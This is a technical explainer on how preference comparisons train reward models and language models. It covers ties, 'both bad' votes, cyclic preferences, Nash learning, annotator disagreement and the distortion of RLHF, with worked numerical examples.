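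Ties can end up counted as half-wins even when annotators have no tie button. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, assume that annotators who would have called a tie choose at random when forced to pick a response. They prove that, if the Rao-Kupper model is true, a Bradley-Terry model trained on these choices underestimates the size of every nonzero reward gap, however much data there is. The error is at most log((1 + θ²)/(2θ)), which is 0.22 when θ is 2 and 0.96 when θ is 5. When θ is 5, small gaps shrink by about 44%.

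The result depends on annotators picking at random when the difference they perceive is below the threshold. In Rao and Kupper's account, these annotators still have a faint impression of which response is better. If they followed that impression when forced to choose, the Bradley-Terry formula would hold exactly.

Liu, Ge and Zhu tested a correction on a large collection of human comparisons released by Anthropic. With θ set to 5, a small DPO model's accuracy at predicting held-out choices rose from 53.3% to 60.4%. The gain is consistent with their account, but the correction also changes how strongly training pushes the scores apart, which could raise accuracy for other reasons.

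### Training on ties

Developers who train with DPO have usually discarded near-ties. Chen, Yang and colleagues report that the developers of Llama 3, Meta's language model, kept only pairs in which one response was clearly better. To test the effect of including ties, Chen and Yang's team built two versions of DPO, one using the Rao-Kupper formulas and one using Davidson's. They set the parameters so that equally good responses would tie half the time.

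Their main experiments were on translation into English from Chinese and French. For each sentence they generated 32 translations and scored them with an automatic metric. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. In a third experiment, on summaries, they used a DPO model to pick out the ties.

Ordinary DPO has no tie label, so in its training data the slightly higher-scoring response in each tied pair counted as the winner. Adding these pairs made the trained models worse at nearly every distance from the reference model. Adding ties did not make the two new versions worse. They performed about as well as ordinary DPO trained on clear pairs alone and stayed closer to the reference model.

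The new versions also gave tied translations closer scores. On held-out Chinese sentences, the score difference within tied pairs averaged 0.7 for ordinary DPO trained only on clear pairs, with a standard deviation of 13.2. Ordinary DPO therefore often assigned a probability near 1 to one of two equally rated translations being better. For the Rao-Kupper version trained with ties, the mean difference was 0.0 and the standard deviation was 1.3. This version correctly identified 71.7% of tied pairs, compared with 33.1% for ordinary DPO, but its accuracy on clear pairs was lower, at 74.5% compared with 87.1%.

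These ties came from automatic scores, so the experiments do not show what happens with ties judged by people. At a reward gap of zero, DPO leaves the odds between the two responses as they were in the reference model, so a tie doesn't train the model to produce both equally often.

Liu, Ge and Zhu used two language models to judge whether the responses in each of more than 160,000 pairs were equally good. The labels depended heavily on the model, with Llama 3 labeling 847 pairs as ties and Qwen2 labeling 3,553. A version of DPO that used the tie labels performed increasingly well against ordinary DPO as the share of ties in the training data rose. With Llama 3 as the labeler and Qwen2 as the evaluator, it won more than half the time once ties exceeded a fifth of the data. Its results were slightly weaker with the roles reversed.

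Later methods differ in how they treat ties. *Beyond Pairs* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) arranges responses in layers from best to worst and applies no training pressure between responses in the same layer. Equal and incomparable responses go into the same layer, so the method doesn't distinguish them. Applying no pressure seems reasonable when responses cannot be ranked, since nothing justifies forcing their scores together. When responses are known to be equal, however, it wastes that information, which the Rao-Kupper and Davidson versions use by pushing the gap between the scores toward zero.

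*PLC-DPO* (2026) estimates for each pair whether the recorded label is correct, reversed or really a tie. On pairs that several people had judged, its tie probability was highest when those people favored a tie, intermediate when they were split and lowest when they agreed on a winner. The method treats disagreement partly as a tie, although split votes may come from people with strong and opposite preferences. Its average win rate against ordinary DPO rose from 58.3% with no artificial ties added to the training data to 68.5% when they made up 30% of it, with a small dip in between.

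Constructing ties, rather than collecting them from annotators, avoids the question of what an annotator meant by a tie. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) take a preferred response and change only a feature that should not matter, such as its length. Each version counts as the winner half the time. The average penalty is 0.69 if the model scores the two versions equally and 2.02 if it scores them 4 units apart, so training discourages the model from rewarding length. A tie has no effect on training if the model already scores the versions equally. In their experiments, choosing the most useful ties reduced reliance on irrelevant features about as much as a larger random selection did. The method requires knowing in advance which changes don't affect quality.

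### Rejecting both responses

Ordinary ties do not identify the absolute quality of the responses, because the probabilities in the Rao-Kupper and Davidson models, as in Bradley-Terry, depend on the responses' strengths only through their ratio.

Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, use both-bad votes to fix this. They trained language models on up to 1.5 million votes from Chatbot Arena to read a prompt and predict how well each of 130 AI models would answer it. Their "grounded" Rao-Kupper model adds a fictitious bad competitor with a quality of zero, and therefore a strength of 1:

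P(A wins) = u / (u + θv + 1)

P(B wins) = v / (v + θu + 1)

P(both bad) = 1 / (1 + u + v).

The remaining probability goes to an ordinary tie. (The paper's printed formula for a tie leaves out B's chance of winning.) Raising or lowering both qualities by the same amount now changes the predicted votes. With θ at 2 and A always four times as strong as B, the model predicts:

| Strengths of A and B | A wins | B wins | Tie | Both bad |
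|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 and 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.67 |
| 4 and 1 | 0.57 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| 40 and 10 | 0.66 | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.02 |

From each row to the next, both qualities rise by 2.3 and the gap stays at 1.39, so the Bradley-Terry model would predict that A wins 80% of the time in every row. In the grounded model, if the both-bad share is one in six, u + v must be 5, and the shares of the other votes then determine u, v and θ. The votes therefore identify the absolute level. Because the model fits separate scores for each prompt, they also identify the constant that comparisons leave free on every prompt.

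Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, distinguishes scales with a meaningful zero, such as length, from scales without one, such as temperature in Celsius. Both-bad votes give quality a meaningful zero, but its meaning depends on the voters' standards. A response with a quality of zero is as good as the fictitious competitor, which represents what voters consider barely unacceptable. If voters expect more of a medical answer than of a poem, zero is a higher standard for the medical answer.

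The formula also treats the two responses as separate chances of satisfying the voter. If a response of strength 1 appears beside a hopeless one, the predicted both-bad share is one half. If it appears beside an exact copy of itself, the predicted share falls to one third, even though the copy is acceptable only if the original is. The model will therefore tend to make inaccurate predictions for pairs that share a serious error, like the two answers that recommended the same drug.

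Frick and colleagues tested their grounded models on Chatbot Arena by using them to route each prompt to the AI model with the highest predicted score. The best of these routers earned a rating of 1389, against 1364 for the strongest single model available to it. This is good evidence that the predicted ranking on each prompt is useful. It doesn't test the absolute level of the scores, because adding 10 to every score wouldn't change which model receives each prompt.

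In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) represent the voter's standard as a threshold, and the voter rejects both answers when the better one falls short of it. Raising the threshold by 1 unit has the same effect as lowering both qualities by 1 unit. In the grounded model, either change would raise the both-bad share for strengths of 4 and 1 from 17% to 35%, and it would be impossible to tell from the votes which had happened.

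Thresholds seem to change over time. On Chatbot Arena, the share of "both bad" votes for pairs of unchanged models rose by 1.71 percentage points a month between May 2023 and August 2024, while the stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no trend in 2024. A grounded model refitted each month would have made the unchanged models appear to get worse.

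## Preferences that form cycles

Every model described so far gives each response a single number for its quality, which puts the responses in order. But an annotator may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no set of qualities can match all three preferences. The coffee drinker's ties were less of a problem because that person's preferences were all for more sugar.

### Where cycles come from

One person can produce a cycle by weighing several attributes. In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky offered students a series of gambles, each with a slightly smaller prize than the one before and a slightly better chance of winning. Some students ignored the small difference in chances between neighboring gambles and chose the larger prize, but chose the better chance when comparing the first gamble with the last. They therefore preferred each gamble to the next, but the last to the first. Tversky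 had picked these students because an earlier session suggested that they would behave this way. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) notes that whether people in general have such preferences is an old research question.

*TAME* (2026), a study of how self-improving AI systems should decide which revisions to accept, has an example with three categories. Call them accuracy, clarity and brevity:

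| Category | Response A | Response B | Response C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Clarity | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Brevity | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

B beats A in two categories, C beats B in two, and A beats C in two. A system that accepts any revision that wins in most categories will go from A to B to C and back to A forever. All three responses average 0.6, so a system that requires a higher average will accept none of these changes.

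*Beyond Arrow* (2026) found widespread cycles in real scores. It treated measures such as accuracy, running time and output length as votes on which language model was better in each subject of MMLU, a standard test of knowledge. However, a subject counted as having a cycle if any three models formed one under any three of six measures, which is an easy condition to meet.

A group's majority preferences can form a cycle even if every member has a consistent ranking, as the Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785. Suppose a third of annotators rank three responses ABC from best to worst, a third rank them BCA, and a third rank them CAB. Then two thirds prefer A to B (the ABC and CAB groups), two thirds prefer B to C (ABC and BCA), and two thirds prefer C to A (BCA and CAB).

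Cycles can also arise by chance. If an annotator flips a coin for each of three pairs, two of the eight equally likely sets of answers are cycles, so a quarter of triples will be cyclic. Annotators with a fixed ranking also make errors, which can create cycles. If they picked the worse response one time in five, 16% of triples would be cyclic. That error rate would explain the repeated judgments in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*.

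Errors cause fewer cycles when the responses are further apart. Under the Bradley-Terry model, three responses spaced 1 unit apart form a cycle 13% of the time, and three spaced 2 units apart form one 3% of the time.

### What the Bradley-Terry model does with a cycle

Munos and colleagues prove that when the data cover all pairs equally often, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model reproduces each response's average win rate, also called its Borda score. In Condorcet's example, each of the three responses beats one rival with probability 2/3 and loses to the other with probability 2/3, so its average win rate is 1/2. The model therefore gives all three the same quality and predicts a win probability of 1/2 for every pair.

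With 10,000 votes on each pair, there is no real doubt about any of the three majorities. Yet the model produces the same output as it would for three copies of one response, or for annotators who flipped coins. The problem is hard to detect from the training loss, which averages 0.69 per comparison, against 0.64 for a model that predicts the majorities correctly.

If the data contain no comparisons of C with A, the model fits the other two majorities exactly. It scores A 0.69 above B and B 0.69 above C, so it predicts that A beats C with probability 0.80, but the true probability is 0.33. Datasets with only two responses per prompt cannot reveal a cycle, because a cycle needs at least three responses.

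A small change in the population can also turn the equal scores into a ranking. If the ABC group grows to 34% of annotators and the other two shrink to 33% each, A has the highest average win rate, 50.5%, and so the highest score. A language model trained only to maximize this score would always answer A, although 66% of annotators prefer C to A.

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that a reward model can match the majority preference between every pair of responses if and only if those preferences contain no cycle. They also prove that, with three or more annotators, at least one cycle becomes almost certain as the number of responses grows. If three annotators rank three responses at random, the chance of a cycle is only 1 in 18, but a large set of responses contains many triples that could form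 one.

This result is limited evidence about real annotators because it assumes that their rankings are close to random. The model sets a fixed limit on how many times as likely one ranking can be as another. Ten responses have 3.6 million possible rankings, so even if one ranking were a thousand times as likely as each of the others, only 0.03% of annotators would hold it. Annotators who share a dislike of false or rude answers agree far more than that.

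### Models that can represent cycles

One way to keep a cycle is to train a model that reads two responses together and predicts which one annotators will prefer. Ranking 100 responses this way takes 4,950 comparisons, and the predictions can depend on which response comes first. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, propose a general preference model that reads each response once and gives it several coordinates instead of one score. With two coordinates, (a₁, a₂) for A and (b₁, b₂) for B, the model is

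s(A over B) = a₁b₂ − a₂b₁

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−s)).

Swapping A and B reverses the sign of s, a property called skew symmetry, so the two probabilities add up to 1. If every response has a second coordinate of 1, s equals a₁ − b₁ and the model reduces to Bradley-Terry.

Placing the three responses evenly around a circle, with A at (0.895, 0), B at (−0.447, 0.775) and C at (−0.447, −0.775), reproduces Condorcet's example. Then s(A over B) is 0.895 × 0.775 − 0 × (−0.447), or 0.69, which gives a probability of 2/3. The scores for B over C and for C over A are also 0.69. In general, a response beats those less than half a turn counterclockwise from it, so when responses are evenly spaced around the circle, none beats all the others.

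The full model adds up the scores from several pairs of coordinates, with weights that depend on the prompt. With enough coordinates, it can represent any set of comparison probabilities strictly between 0 and 1. Zhang and colleagues tested it on artificial cycles built from a dataset that rates responses on qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. It predicted 100% of the comparisons correctly, while Bradley-Terry models scored between 50% and 62.9%. Zhang and colleagues compare the Bradley-Terry results to random guessing, but those models could have reached at most about 67%, because any ranking of a three-way cycle gets at least one of the three comparisons wrong.

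On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, the general model raised average accuracy from 74.9% to 82.3% when built on a small language model and from 90.6% to 91.9% when built on a larger one. These gains are not evidence that people's preferences are cyclic, because each test item has one better and one worse answer, so a single score could in principle get every item right. The extra coordinates may just make the model easier to train.

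A cycle can also exist among responses that all lose to a better one. Suppose a fourth response, D, beats each of A, B and C with probability 0.9. Two coordinates cannot represent this, because A, B and C surround the center of the circle. Wherever D is placed, at least one of them lies outside the half-turn containing the responses that D beats.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, therefore split the score into two parts:

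s(A over B) = (reward of A − reward of B) + cyclic score of A over B.

Here A, B and C have equal rewards, and D's reward is 2.20 higher. The cyclic part adds the 0.69 advantage that each of A, B and C has over the next in the cycle. The split between rewards and cyclic part is unique if each response's cyclic scores must average zero, because the rewards alone then determine each response's average score.

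In simulations with one dominant response and a cycle among three others, the split model learned faster and ended up more accurate than the general preference model. On RewardBench 2, where a model has to pick the best of several answers, the gains were small. With a small base model, the split model's best average was 57.6%, against 56.4% for the best rival. With a larger one, it was 71.0% against 70.1%. Removing individual design features from the larger version changed its average by between −0.97 and +0.58 points, so its lead of 0.85 points is weak evidence that the cyclic part helps. The size of the cyclic part also doesn't measure how cyclic people's preferences are. The theory requires the coordinates to average zero, but they did not in a trained version that Huang and colleagues checked, so the "cyclic" part probably contained some of the ranking.

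In *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) report a larger benefit from using several coordinates. They trained a language model on a general preference model's scores, keeping three pairs of coordinates separate so that no single aspect of quality could dominate. The model won 56.5% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test judged by another language model, against 41.9% for a version trained with a Bradley-Terry reward model. They attribute the gain to preventing the model from exploiting one aspect, such as length, at the expense of the rest. This is a reason to measure quality in several dimensions even if preferences don't cycle.

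### What "best" means without a ranking

If majorities form a cycle, there may be no response that beats all the others. Munos and colleagues propose aiming instead for a mixture of responses that no alternative beats more than half the time. In Condorcet's example, a model that always answers A loses two thirds of the time to one that always answers C. A model that gives A, B and C equally often wins half the time against C, because its probability of winning is 1/3 when it answers A, 2/3 when it answers B and 1/2 when it also answers C.

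This mixture is the Nash equilibrium of a game in which two players each choose a mixture of responses and try to be preferred more often. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 guarantees that an equilibrium exists. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) also calls it a von Neumann winner. If one response beats each of the others by a majority, the equilibrium is that response alone. Liu, Long and colleagues prove that if no response does, and there are no exact ties, the equilibrium mixes at least three responses.

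The equilibrium also changes gradually with the population. When the ABC group grew to 34%, A alone had the highest Bradley-Terry score. The Nash solution in that case is to choose A and C 34% of the time each and B 32%.

To find the equilibrium in practice, Munos and colleagues generate one response from the model they are training and another from a blend of its current and starting versions. A preference model then estimates how likely people are to prefer the first response, and this probability serves as the trained model's reward. Simpler methods, in which a model competes only with itself, may be unstable. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents a stabilized version and proves that it converges.

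A Nash solution guarantees only that no alternative will do better on average. In Condorcet's example, for every response a user might get, there is another that two thirds of annotators prefer. If a developer can tell which group a user belongs to, giving each user their favorite is better for everyone than any mixture. The solution also doesn't indicate how good the responses are in absolute terms, since three dangerous answers can form a cycle as easily as three helpful ones.

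### How often cycles occur

People can be very consistent about things they know well. In *Consensus and fragmentation in academic publication preferences*, Van Buskirk, Hohmann and colleagues (2026) asked 3,510 US professors which of two journals or conferences they would rather publish in, and collected 163,002 comparisons. Only 3.3% of the comparisons contradicted the ranking inferred from the same person's answers, and 55.7% of the professors had no contradictions. The contradictions were concentrated among lower-ranked journals, where preferences were probably weaker.

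These figures may understate how often people's preferences cycle. Each professor made about 46 comparisons among roughly 15 journals, which have 105 possible pairs, so some cycles would have gone undetected. Journals also have an established order of prestige, unlike two chatbot answers that an annotator is reading for the first time.

Other studies have measured cycles in language models used as judges. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had two models judge answers to the 805 instructions in AlpacaEval. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) had a model called JEV compare every pair among 80 responses, which gives 82,160 triples.

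| Study | Judge | Share of triples that violate transitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | 4.0% to 8.5% |
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 20.9% to 22.9% |
| *JEV versus LLMs* | JEV | 0.8% |

The rates depend on how close the responses are in quality, so they are not directly comparable. GPT-4-Turbo's rate was 4.0% when one of the three competing models was clearly best and another clearly worst, and 8.5% when all three were similar. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate was over 20% in every case, not far from the 25% that coin flips would produce.

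### Telling real cycles from noise

Much of the inconsistency of language-model judges comes from the order of the responses in the prompt. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, order affected at least one of the three comparisons for more than 96% of instructions. Xu and colleagues still found some cycles among instructions where GPT-4-Turbo made the same choices in both orders, so order was not the only cause.

*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) removed every verdict that changed with the order of the summaries and found cycles in at most 1.7% of the remaining triples. Four of the eight conditions had none, although zero cycles in 117 triples is compatible with a true rate of about 2.5%. The filter probably removes close comparisons, where cycles of every kind are most likely, so a low rate after filtering doesn't prove that the discarded cycles were noise.

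Repeating the comparisons is a better test. Under the Bradley-Terry model, chance cycles are equally likely to run in either direction. If a different random annotator judges each pair in Condorcet's example, the cycle from A to B to C and back to A appears eight times as often as its reverse. Counting cycles in a single run cannot show whether one direction is more common. In *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026), Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues point out that one judge could repeat the same cycle in every run, while another could produce a ranking that has no cycles but changes from run to run. When they had three language models prioritize homeless households and emergency patients, Llama produced the fewest cycles, but Qwen's rankings were the most stable across runs.

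In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) used repeated judgments to test whether noise around a single ranking could explain the inconsistencies. Seven language models compared 50 items on each of four tasks, judging each pair several times, in both orders and with four wordings of the question. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, a single ranking with equal noise implies that A beats C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. The models broke this rule by more than chance would explain, even with the order and wording held fixed. In a task that asked whom a runaway car should hit, GPT-OSS 20B chose to hit a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but strongly favored hitting the old woman over the athlete.

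Preferences can break this rule without forming a cycle. He and Natenzon's models give every item a single quality but can still break the rule because some pairs are harder to compare than others. In *JEV versus LLMs*, the results depend heavily on which rule is tested. A beat C more often than not, as expected, in 98.4% of the triples tested, but A's probability of beating C was at least as high as both A's probability of beating B and B's probability of beating C in only 80.2%.

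Chawla and colleagues argue that a language model behaves like a group of people with different but consistent rankings, one of which determines each answer. Such a group would produce cycles as Condorcet's voters do. A mixture of rankings often predicted new choices better than a single ranking did. But in eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, the fitted mixture contained essentially one ranking. Those eight had also failed the test for a single ranking with equal noise, so unequal noise or some other cause probably explains their results.

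Two of the tasks had correct answers: which of two cities has more people, and which of two isotopes has the longer half-life. The models' choices were intransitive on these tasks too. Populations cannot form a cycle, so at least some of the inconsistencies that persist across repetitions are systematic mistakes.

### Cycles and ratings

An annotator who rates A, B and C gives three numbers, which cannot form a cycle. Ratings therefore remove cycles that come from mistakes in comparison, but they also hide cycles that reflect the annotator's actual preferences.

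If careless choices caused the cycle, losing it does not harm the ranking, but it removes a sign of the problem. The same carelessness will make the ratings noisy, and a single set of ratings contains no contradiction that would reveal it.

When people disagree, ratings can preserve the cycle as long as nobody averages them. Munos and colleagues give an example with three people's scores:

| Response | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Average |
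|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| B | 1 | 6 | 8 | 5 |
| C | 3 | 5 | 7 | 5 |

Two of the three people rate A above B, two rate B above C, and two rate C above A. The average ratings are equal, so they don't show the disagreement, and neither does the Bradley-Terry model.

Developers who work with comparisons also often treat cycles as errors. The pipeline behind *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a family of reward models, corrects or gives less weight to labels that create cycles and contradict a trusted reward model. *Voting with the Graph* (2025), which filters AI judgments, assumes that most cycles are random errors but concedes that responses with different strengths can produce legitimate ones. Removing a legitimate cycle means discarding a real majority preference. In Condorcet's example, dropping the preference for C over A leaves the ranking ABC, but dropping either of the other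 two preferences would leave a different ranking with equal support.

The hardest case is one person who weighs several attributes. To give an overall rating, that person must decide how much clarity or brevity to give up for accuracy, and a system that improves its own answers needs some such decision to avoid returning to answers it has already replaced. But if the person has no settled view of the trade-off, the rating will look more definite than the preference behind it. Rating each attribute separately avoids this. In the *TAME* example, the separate scores show both that the three responses have the same average and that each is better than one of the others in two categories.

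## What comparisons lose when annotators disagree

A cycle is a visible sign that annotators disagree, but disagreement can also leave no trace in the votes. If half the annotators choose A and half choose B, they may all be indifferent, or they may form two camps with strong and opposite preferences. A small group may also care a great deal about A while everyone else slightly prefers B. The table shows all three cases, assuming that each person chooses by the Bradley-Terry formula with their own utilities:

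| Population | Share choosing A | Same answer when asked twice | Average advantage of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is indifferent | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Half prefer A by 5, half prefer B by 5 | 50% | 99% | 0 |
| 20% prefer A by 5, 80% prefer B by 0.5 | 50% | 62% | 0.6 |

These populations produce the same data if each person votes once, no matter how many people vote, even though A is clearly better on average in the last one.

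Whether annotators are indifferent or split into two camps can matter even when the average utilities are equal. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) compares a response that gives everyone a utility of 2 with one that gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. Both average 2, but a developer who wants to avoid serving half the users badly would choose the first, for instance by multiplying people's utilities instead of adding them (2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1). One vote per person can't guide that choice, because half the people would vote for each response.

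Asking each person twice would distinguish the three populations in the table. More generally, Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person can be enough to recover the whole distribution of preferences if people's utilities depend in a simple way on known features of the responses. Asking people to pick the best of three responses can also help, as can recording how long they take to choose.

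### Why pooled votes don't measure average utility

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgment but is missing from the reward model's input. The main example is the annotator's identity. Another is the instruction the annotator followed, if some annotators were told to reward helpfulness and others harmlessness.

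Bradley-Terry training on pooled data provably ranks responses by their Borda scores, or average win rates, whatever the hidden context is. As with cyclic preferences, the best-fitting model reproduces each response's average win rate, because if a response won more often than predicted, raising its score would improve the fit. The predicted win rate rises with the model's score, so a response with a higher Borda score also has a higher model score.

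The theorem assumes that the model can give each response any score, but real reward models compute scores from features of the text. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that when the score is limited to a weighted sum of fixed features, training can produce a model that ranks one response above another even though every annotator prefers the lower-ranked one.

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions. Its developer asks customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students in the United States pay for college. Suppose 80% of the customers have high incomes and lose 1 unit of utility from reading it, while the other 20% gain 10. The average gain is 1.2, but 80% of customers vote against including the information. The reward model will score it 1.39 lower than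 the alternative, and the chatbot will learn to leave it out.

Noisy choices reduce the margin but do not reverse it. If each student follows the Bradley-Terry formula, 27% of high-income students and nearly all low-income students choose the information, which gives it 42% of the vote. If low-income students gained 100, its share would still be 42%, and the average gain would be 19.2. If they gained only 2, its share would be 39%, and the average gain would be −0.4. Once someone is almost certain to choose a response, a stronger preference for it adds almost nothing to its share of the vote.

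If the students make no errors, the vote is 80 to 20 whether low-income students gain 2 or 10. The information is worse on average in one case and better in the other, so an algorithm that always gives the same answer to the same data must be wrong in one of them. Siththaranjan and colleagues use this to prove that no such algorithm can always rank responses by average utility, even with unlimited comparisons. This is the same problem as with the hospital and the law firm, except that the trade-off is between people instead of prompts.

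Noise doesn't remove the problem. Halpern and colleagues explain that pooled votes would identify average utility only if the chance of choosing a response rose linearly with the utility gap, in which case the average vote would directly measure the average gap. The Bradley-Terry curve flattens at both ends, so it underweights large gaps.

Borda scores can mislead even when every majority prefers the response with the higher average utility. Suppose annotators choose without error and have these utilities:

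| Response | Utility to 60% | Utility to 40% | Average utility | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Response A beats both B and C by 60 to 40 and has the highest average utility. B gets the highest Borda score because everyone prefers it to C. Adding a paraphrase of C raises B's score to 0.8 and leaves A's at 0.6, although the paraphrase offers users nothing new. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to responses with many near-copies, but it depends on how one measures similarity.

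They also note that many developers reduce the votes on each pair to a majority verdict before training. The model then ranks responses by how many majority contests they win, which puts A first. But in the college example, taking the majority treats an 80-to-20 vote as unanimous.

Disagreement is sometimes harmless. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by average utility if people's deviations from the average are independent and identically distributed across responses and a mild technical condition holds. This means that opinions must vary around their average in the same way for every response, and that liking one response more than most people do must not predict how much someone likes another. Small idiosyncratic tastes might come close to meeting these conditions. The college example doesn't meet them, because the value of the aid information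 is 2.2 below its average for most students and 8.8 above it for the rest, while the alternative is worth the same to everyone.

A Borda score can also be read as an average percentile, meaning the share of responses that a given response beats for each person, averaged over people. A person's favorite therefore counts the same whether they prefer it by a wide margin or a narrow one. This works against low-income students here, but it also limits the influence of people with extreme views. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. To detect such cases, they propose distributional preference learning, which predicts a range of utilities for each response.

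### Compromises and changing winners

DPO has the same property. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, show that it raises the probability of responses in the order of their Borda scores. In their example, three equally large groups want summaries of different lengths:

| Summary | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
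| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average utility but the highest Borda score, although it wins only 50.3% of comparisons against each of the other two. A DPO model that stays close to a reference model would therefore produce all three lengths about equally often. The loss becomes serious if training strongly favors the highest score, because the model then writes only medium summaries.

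The winner can also depend on how often the developer samples each response for comparison. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally large groups and three responses, whose utilities averaged across the groups are 4.5, 5 and 4. The second response has the highest Borda score when the third makes up 2% of the sampled responses, but the first overtakes it when the third makes up 4%. The groups' preferences are the same in both cases, and more data would not help.

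To see how often this might happen, the researchers used 1,519 survey questions from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organization. They treated the answer options as competing responses and estimated each political group's utilities from its answers. Changing how often each option appeared in simulated comparisons could alter the Borda ranking for 306 questions (20%) and the top option for 136. The groups and their answers were real, but the utilities came from an assumed model of choice. The results are therefore evidence that ordinary disagreement can produce the effect, but they don't show how often it affects chatbots.

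### How much average utility is lost

These examples show that relying on comparisons can lead to the wrong response, but not how bad the mistake can be. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure this with distortion. Distortion is the highest average utility any model could achieve, divided by the average utility of the model a training method produces, for the population where this ratio is largest. A method with a distortion of 2 always achieves at least half of the best possible average utility.

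They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that each person follows the Bradley-Terry formula, with the utility gap multiplied by a number β. A higher β means more consistent choices. They prove that if each person makes one comparison and there are many possible responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β)).

Nash learning, the method that looks for a mixture of responses no alternative can beat, achieves exactly this bound. Choosing the response with the highest Borda score, which is what RLHF does when nothing keeps it near a reference model, can do about twice as badly. Gölz and colleagues had left open whether its distortion might grow with the square of β. Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, prove that it is never more than twice the best possible bound. Combining the two papers gives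 these guarantees:

| β | Chance of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest possible distortion | Proven limit for the Borda winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 2.53 | 5.07 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 5.00 | 10.00 |

The guarantees get worse as people become more consistent. When β is low, the curve is nearly straight over the range of possible gaps, so vote shares track average utility fairly well. When β is high, people almost always choose what they prefer, so their votes contain little information about how much they prefer it. Alipour and Goyal also show that asking people only for their favorite among many responses can be much worse than asking for comparisons, because similar responses split the vote.

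The worst case resembles the last row of the table of 50-50 splits. Suppose β is 5 and 2.5% of people get a utility of 1 from response A and nothing from any other. The rest get nothing from A and 0.01 from every other response. Every comparison then splits about 50-50, so no method can identify A from the comparisons, even though A's average utility is about 0.025, or about 2.5 times the 0.010 average of every other response.

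The difference behind that ratio is only 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1. If every response gave everyone 0.5 more utility, the comparisons would stay the same but the ratio would fall to 1.03. Distortion depends on the absolute level of utility, which comparisons do not identify. Distortion is useful for comparing training methods, but a distortion of 5 does not mean that users are losing most of what a chatbot could give them.

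Gölz and colleagues' most worrying result concerns RLHF as developers normally use it, with a penalty that keeps the trained model close to a reference model. They prove that distortion in this setting can grow exponentially with β. Their construction has three responses, A, B and C. In an instance with β = 10, all but one person in 5,000 get utilities of 0.1 from A, 0 from B and 1 from C. The remaining person gets 1 from B and 0 from the others.

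A is 500 times better than B on average. But C beats both almost every time, and B's rare wins against C, which come mostly from the one person in 5,000, are slightly more frequent than A's. If C appears 30,000 times as often as A or B in the comparisons, the comparisons with C determine the scores, and B scores higher than A. This matters if the reference model almost never produces C, because the trained model is then left with A and B, and it produces B.

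The result requires the comparisons to consist almost entirely of a response that the model will hardly ever give. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a 2026 reply by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues that shares an author with the original paper, shows that the exponential loss comes from this mismatch. For a version of RLHF that limits how extreme rewards can be, the distortion in a representative case is roughly proportional to β times the size of the mismatch, measured on a logarithmic scale. If the compared responses come from the reference model, the distortion is proportional to β, which is the best possible growth rate.

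*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* calls RLHF "a decent utilitarian aligner" in its subtitle, which is fair when RLHF is compared with other methods that use the same votes. The paper describes the loss as moderate unless the mismatch is extreme, and developers can reduce the mismatch by collecting comparisons of responses from the model they are about to train. However, the lower limit that Gölz and colleagues proved still applies. In the college example, which has only two responses and no mismatch, RLHF still leaves out the aid information.

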